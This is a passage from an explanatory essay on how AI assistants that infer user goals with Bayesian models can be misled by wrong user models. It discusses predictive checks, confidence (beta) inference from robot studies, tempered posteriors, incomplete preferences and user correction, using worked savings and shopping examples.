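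Useful inference is still possible if designers supply reasonable assumptions, but this result means that the assistant can't check all of them against the user's behaviour. Hong and colleagues, for example, assumed that the data identified a unique goal, so their limit on errors doesn't address this problem.

### Users who have no fixed goal

So far we have assumed that there is a true goal for the assistant to find. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that there may not be one. An assistant in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it always assumes that the person has one. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, justice and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no utility function can fully describe what a person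 values.

The assistant's posterior will converge even if the user has no settled goal. The shopper who chose the cheap version 70% of the time might have been torn between thrift and quality instead of following a habit. After 200 choices, the assistant would still be 99.8% sure that the shopper wanted to spend as little as possible, even though they remained undecided.

Spizzirri adds that an assistant can change what a user's choices mean. Suppose its designers require it to get users' consent before doing anything important. As users come to trust the assistant, they agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets their consent, but that consent may no longer show that they chose freely and independently.

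One reply is to let the assistant leave some options unranked. Spizzirri answers that it must still act, whether by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking the person, and he thinks asking about every decision is impractical on a large scale. This objection applies much more strongly to a system that manages someone's affairs for years than to an adviser, which can describe the fund and the account and leave the choice to the user. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

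Another reply is that the assistant can keep updating its estimate as the user changes. Spizzirri calls this the right direction, but objects that each update replaces one fixed target with another and leaves the framework for interpreting the user unchanged. The theory of misspecification supports part of this objection, because an assistant that moves between hypotheses as the user changes will still go wrong if none of them fits. The experiments in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* show that a robot can help people who don't yet know what they like. But each option in those simulations had a fixed average payoff, so the experiments don't cover people who have no settled preferences to discover.

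The objection also matters less for some questions. Whether a user will need their savings within a year depends mostly on their bills and plans, which they can know even if they are unsure about their deepest values. Someone who can't rank every possible life may still clearly prefer one savings product to another. Spizzirri's argument is philosophical and relies on a contested view of values, so it doesn't show how often people lack a preference about the choice in front of them.

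If the user is truly undecided, a recommendation may help to create the preference that the assistant thinks it has found. The user then acts on the advice, and the assistant counts the action as evidence that it was right. This argument is most convincing for decisions such as whether to leave a secure job or spend savings on a parent's care.

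## Can an assistant notice or withstand a wrong user model?

Bayes' rule compares the assistant's hypotheses only with each other, so it can't reveal that all of them are wrong. In the earlier shopping example, the assistant became 99.8% sure that the shopper wanted to spend as little as possible (goal A), although neither of its two hypotheses fitted what the shopper did. To notice this, it would have had to check whether either hypothesis fitted the shopper's behaviour.

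### Checking predictions

In a predictive check, the assistant measures how far the real result is from what its model predicts. Under goal A, the shopper picks the cheap version 90% of the time, so the expected number of cheap choices out of 200 is 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2. The shopper made 140, which is 9.4 standard deviations too few. Goal B, getting good quality, also fits the data poorly. The expected number under that goal is 80, so 140 is 8.7 standard deviations too many.

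The check gives a clear warning well before the posterior becomes nearly certain:

| Choices seen | Probability of goal A | Standard deviations from goal A's prediction | Standard deviations from goal B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 82% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 9.4 | 8.7 |

If the designer sets the alarm at three standard deviations, a single check on a correct model will give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Repeating the check after every choice raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A check also tests only the quantity the designer chose. Someone who buys the expensive version only for presents might still make 180 cheap choices out of 200, and a check on the total would miss the pattern.

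One conversation about savings rarely contains enough behaviour to reveal a wrong user model. The assistant that put the probability of "I want it to grow" at 0.1 for users with a deadline, when it was really 0.6, would see nothing odd in a single user saying it. A developer with records of many users could find the error. Among 100 users, the model predicts that 66 will make the remark (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66), but 81 do, a gap of 3.2 standard deviations. The developer would still have to work out which part of the model is wrong.

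### Treating surprise as a reason for doubt

An assistant can also check its user model as part of its inference. In the Boltzmann formula, β represents how reliably a person picks the better action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reinterprets β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, because someone who seems irrational may have a good reason that the model leaves out. The robot keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and updates it after each action. Surprising behaviour shifts the distribution towards lower values, which spreads the robot's predictions over more actions.

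They tested this on a small drone that has to fly past a person walking across a room. They recorded 16 people walking a total of 48 routes, then played the recordings while a simulated drone flew. The drone rejected any point on its path where it estimated the chance of a collision at more than 1%. They compared inferred confidence with fixed high and fixed low confidence.

In the first test, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that inferred β kept further away from them than the other two did and still reached its destination sooner. In the third, people finished by walking to a goal the drone didn't know about. All three versions kept a similar distance, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster. The walks were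 recordings, so nobody could react to the drone, and the researchers didn't measure whether it would do as well around people who reacted to it.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to learning what a person wants. Someone guides a robot arm as it carries a cup to a table, and the robot infers β and the goal together from the demonstration. It considers three things the person might care about: smooth movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated person showed it how to keep the cup away from their body, which was not on the list, the robot spread probability almost evenly over the goals and concentrated it on the lowest values of β. When a real person demonstrated a goal on the list slightly clumsily, the robot still inferred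 the right goal, with a moderately high β.

If β is low for every goal, the robot can stop and ask, ignore what the person did, or keep averaging over its posterior. When β is 0, every action is equally likely under every goal, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

When a person corrects the robot by pushing it during the task, inferring both together would take too long. The robot therefore estimates β first, then uses the estimate to decide how much to learn about the goal. To estimate β, it compares the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

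β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to move slightly closer to the table, the push was an inefficient way to move it closer, so β̂ is low and the robot learns little from it. In one example, a person repeatedly pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's model included only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned a false preference about the table and began to swing back and forth. With an inferred β, it learned almost nothing and moved smoothly, but it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

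The same method would help the user from the previous section who asks for a fund because it doesn't invest in weapons. The assistant considers only risk and return, and this fund is halfway between the other two on both. However the assistant weights risk and return, the Boltzmann formula gives the request a probability of at most one third, and exactly one third only when β is 0 or the user values all three funds equally. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0 or a value high enough to make the probability 0.12. After three separate requests for the fund, it would be about 96% sure that β is 0, meaning that its model doesn't explain this user. Ignoring the request would then be a poor response, because the request reflects something the model leaves out. The assistant could learn what that is by asking why the user wants that fund.

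Inferring β works much less well for the shopper. If the assistant lowers β to about 39% of its assumed value, goal A predicts 70% cheap choices, which matches the shopper's choices exactly. Goal B can't predict more than 50%. Each choice now shifts the log odds towards A by about 0.082, compared with 0.030 before, so the assistant becomes certain of goal A nearly three times as fast. It concludes that the shopper wants to save money and is careless about it. The low β would still trigger the alarm if the designer had set it at half the usual value, but not at a third.

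Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When a person's goal is missing from the robot's list, the robot can mistake the mismatch for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list grows, because one of the goals on it will usually explain any single action fairly well. They say that only much more input from the person can solve this, because eventually no goal on the list will explain all of it.

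A long run of predictable behaviour can also make an assistant slow to notice a change. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) addresses this by mixing a small share, ε, of the robot's starting probabilities into its current ones before each update. If ε is 0.05 and the robot started out 50% sure that its model was unreliable, that probability is never below 2.5% going into an update. A few surprising actions can then raise it quickly, for example after a long-term saver loses their job.

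### Giving the evidence less weight

An assistant can protect itself without detecting an error by learning less from everything it sees. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(θ | e) ∝ P(e | θ)^η × P(θ)

With a power of 0.1, 200 choices count as much as 20 would in an ordinary update. The log odds for goal A fall from 6.0 to 0.6, and its probability falls from 99.8% to about 65%.

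Tempering would also have prevented the bad savings advice. The assistant with the wrong likelihood treated "I want it to grow" as nine times as probable from a long-term saver, and became too sure to ask about a deadline. Raising the likelihood to any power below about 0.89 would have left it uncertain enough to ask, and the user would have received 6.89 on average instead of 1.11. If the likelihood had been right, the unnecessary question would have reduced the average by only 0.41.

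The loss is greater when the assistant has to learn from behaviour alone. If the shopper had goal A and picked the cheap version 90% of the time, an ordinary posterior would reach 99% after about nine choices on average. With a power of 0.1, it would take about 84.

A designer can choose the power by testing several values on past data, updating on the earlier observations with each value and checking which best predicts the next observation. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen published a well-known method in 2017 that scores each hypothesis's predictions separately, then averages the scores, weighted by the posterior. This favours whichever hypothesis predicts best alone. Goal A predicts the shopper's choices slightly better than goal B, so the method gives little reason to choose a low power. Scoring the combined forecast gives more reason to choose one. After 200 choices, the ordinary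 posterior predicts a cheap choice 90% of the time, while the one with a power of 0.1 predicts it 72% of the time, closer to the true rate of 70%.

Tempering only makes the assistant grow confident more slowly. The assistant still favours goal A, and with a power of 0.1 it would again be 99.8% sure after 2,000 such choices. Tempering also doesn't correct a wrong prior or wrong values for the outcomes.

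### Several models, or several goals at once

A designer who doesn't know the right likelihood can give the assistant more than one. Suppose the probability that someone with a deadline says only "I want it to grow" could be either 0.6 or 0.1. The assistant calculates the value of each option under both models:

| Option | If the probability is 0.6 | If the probability is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the fund | 1.11 | 8.18 |
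| Recommend the account | 3.44 | 3.09 |
| Ask about the deadline first | 6.89 | 7.77 |

Asking is better than recommending the account under both models, so the assistant can rule the account out. It can't rank asking against the fund, because each is better under one model. This indecision arises whenever different options are best under different models, and it is more common with a larger set of models. The assistant then needs another rule, such as choosing the option whose worst result is better. Under that rule it asks, because the worst result is 6.89 for asking and 1.11 for the fund. This rule can make an assistant far too cautious if the set includes an extreme model, and the set offers little protection if every model in it has the same mistake.

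A user may also be unable to rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon) represents such a person with several utility functions. In one version, the user prefers an option only if it is better on all of them. In a simulated example with two utilities, the user chooses between an option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 and another that scores 9.10 and 8.88. Neither option is better on both utilities, so the user keeps the two options. From 100 choices of this kind, a Bayesian program recovered the general shape of both utilities.

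The paper shows why it matters whether people can decline to choose. If someone has to pick an option, they may combine their two utilities with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Their choices will then vary too, most often when the utilities conflict, and an assistant that assumes a single utility will treat this variation as error. The shopper who chose the cheap version 70% of the time could have been torn between thrift and quality in this way, although the assistant that inferred β took them for a careless saver.

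An assistant that is certain of a single utility never defers to a user who seems to make random mistakes. Forcing a rational user to choose between incomparable options can make their choices look like such mistakes, which removes the assistant's reason to consult them. The paper proves that if users can say that two options are incomparable, deferring to a perfectly rational user is never dominated by acting alone. It also criticises the usual way of training language models, because people who compare pairs of answers generally have to pick one.

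An assistant that allows several utilities is sometimes undecided and takes no action. In the savings example, this happens if the user cares about both growth and easy access to the money but can't say how much of one they would give up for the other. The assistant can describe the trade-off, but more data about the user won't settle it.

The paper defends the use of several utilities but makes no case for several sets of probabilities. It considers the objection that an assistant may not know enough to justify precise probabilities, and replies that ordinary Bayesian learning can still discover incomplete preferences. That reply addresses what people's preferences are like, but it doesn't protect an assistant whose likelihoods are wrong, because a single posterior over pairs of utilities can become just as overconfident as one over single goals.

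### Learning from results

An assistant could also do without a model of why the user acts. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistance game played over repeated rounds. In each round, the user sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then observes the reward that both receive. For each action the user can take, the assistant keeps a record of which responses have worked well, and it adapts when they stop working. It needs to know only its own options and the rewards.

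The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between what the pair earned and a benchmark based on the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × reward of the best pair of strategies − reward earned

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on that average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the user and the assistant agree beforehand on a code the user can use to signal, through their actions, that the assistant should switch strategy, the bound on regret improves to roughly √T, and halving the bound on the average takes about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor above 0.63 unless a widely held assumption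 in computer science is false.

This is a weak guarantee for advice. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so we rescale the savings values from −30 and +10 to 0 and 1. The best pair of strategies, in which the user signals their goal and the assistant responds correctly, averages 0.96, so the guaranteed long-run average is about 0.61. An assistant that recommended the fund to everyone would easily exceed this, averaging 0.70, even though its advice does net harm in the original units. The algorithm may do much better than this guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

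The results also depend on three assumptions:

- The assistant sees the true reward after every round. A saver may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and an immediate rating would reward flattery.
- The user follows a particular learning algorithm too. In each round, they work out a good joint strategy from all their past preferences and play their part in it.
- The sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts, so the assistant's actions can't influence it.

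This kind of guarantee requires the third assumption. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the pair can lose a fixed share of the reward in every round. In some games where the user has two possible actions, that share is at least one sixth. This is a worst case, since real users don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant. But advice can change what people want, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

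### A wrong model that predicts well

An error is most dangerous when the model's predictions still match what users say. Suppose the developer who found that 81 users in 100 say "I want it to grow", instead of the 66 the model predicted, blames the prior. Raising the share of long-term savers from 0.70 to 0.89 makes the model predict 81. But the likelihood is still wrong, and the change makes the assistant more overconfident. After the remark, it is now 98.6% sure that the user has a long-term goal, up from 95%, when the correct figure is still 78%.

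The remedies deal with this repaired model very differently:

| Remedy | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Predictive check on users' remarks | Finds no problem and recommends the fund |
| Inferring β from the remarks | Sees nothing surprising and recommends the fund |
| Tempering | Asks about the deadline only if the power is below about 0.34 |
| Several models with a worst-case rule | Asks if one of the models is close to the truth |
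| Learning from observed reward | Can correct itself, but only after some users have lost money |

The developer could expose the error by asking users directly. If 50 users who had made the remark were asked whether they would need the money within a year, about 11 would say yes, while the repaired model predicts fewer than one. Checks are therefore most useful when they compare the assistant's conclusions about users with what those users later report, as well as comparing predicted and actual remarks. Even then, no follow-up can distinguish between two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour in every situation, including the same answers.

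### What easy correction adds

Users can sometimes provide that evidence during the conversation. An assistant that recommends the fund could add that it is assuming the user won't need the money for several years. The user can then check the assumption without knowing anything about the assistant's model. With the same penalty of 2 for a correction as before, recommending the fund to users who say "I want it to grow" is worth 4.78 on average if half of those with a deadline object in time, and 1.11 if none do.

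A user can correct even a badly overconfident assistant. Suppose the repaired model assumes that 95% of people with a deadline, and 5% of those without one, would say that they need the money this year. One such statement lowers the probability of a long-term goal from 98.6% to 79%, so the assistant stops recommending the fund. A tempered assistant should therefore apply the low power to indirect evidence and give explicit corrections their full weight, because a power of 0.1 would make the same statement much less effective.

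Users can correct only the mistakes they notice. Bobu and colleagues call for more research on how a robot can show the person teaching it what it has learned, and on how to seek more varied input. People may notice a robot's mistake in a household task as soon as the arm moves, but they may share the false belief that leads an assistant to give bad advice. A user who thinks the fund is safe for a year, for example, won't object to being offered it. The assistant therefore has to state the fund's risk as well as its own assumption about the deadline.

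Correction also fails if the assistant has no reason to act on it, as with the assistant whose programmer entered the loss of 30 as a gain. A designer can guard against this with a separate rule requiring the assistant to withdraw any recommendation the user rejects, whatever its expected utility. Some users will then reject good advice because of a false belief, so the assistant should tell them the relevant fact before it withdraws the recommendation.
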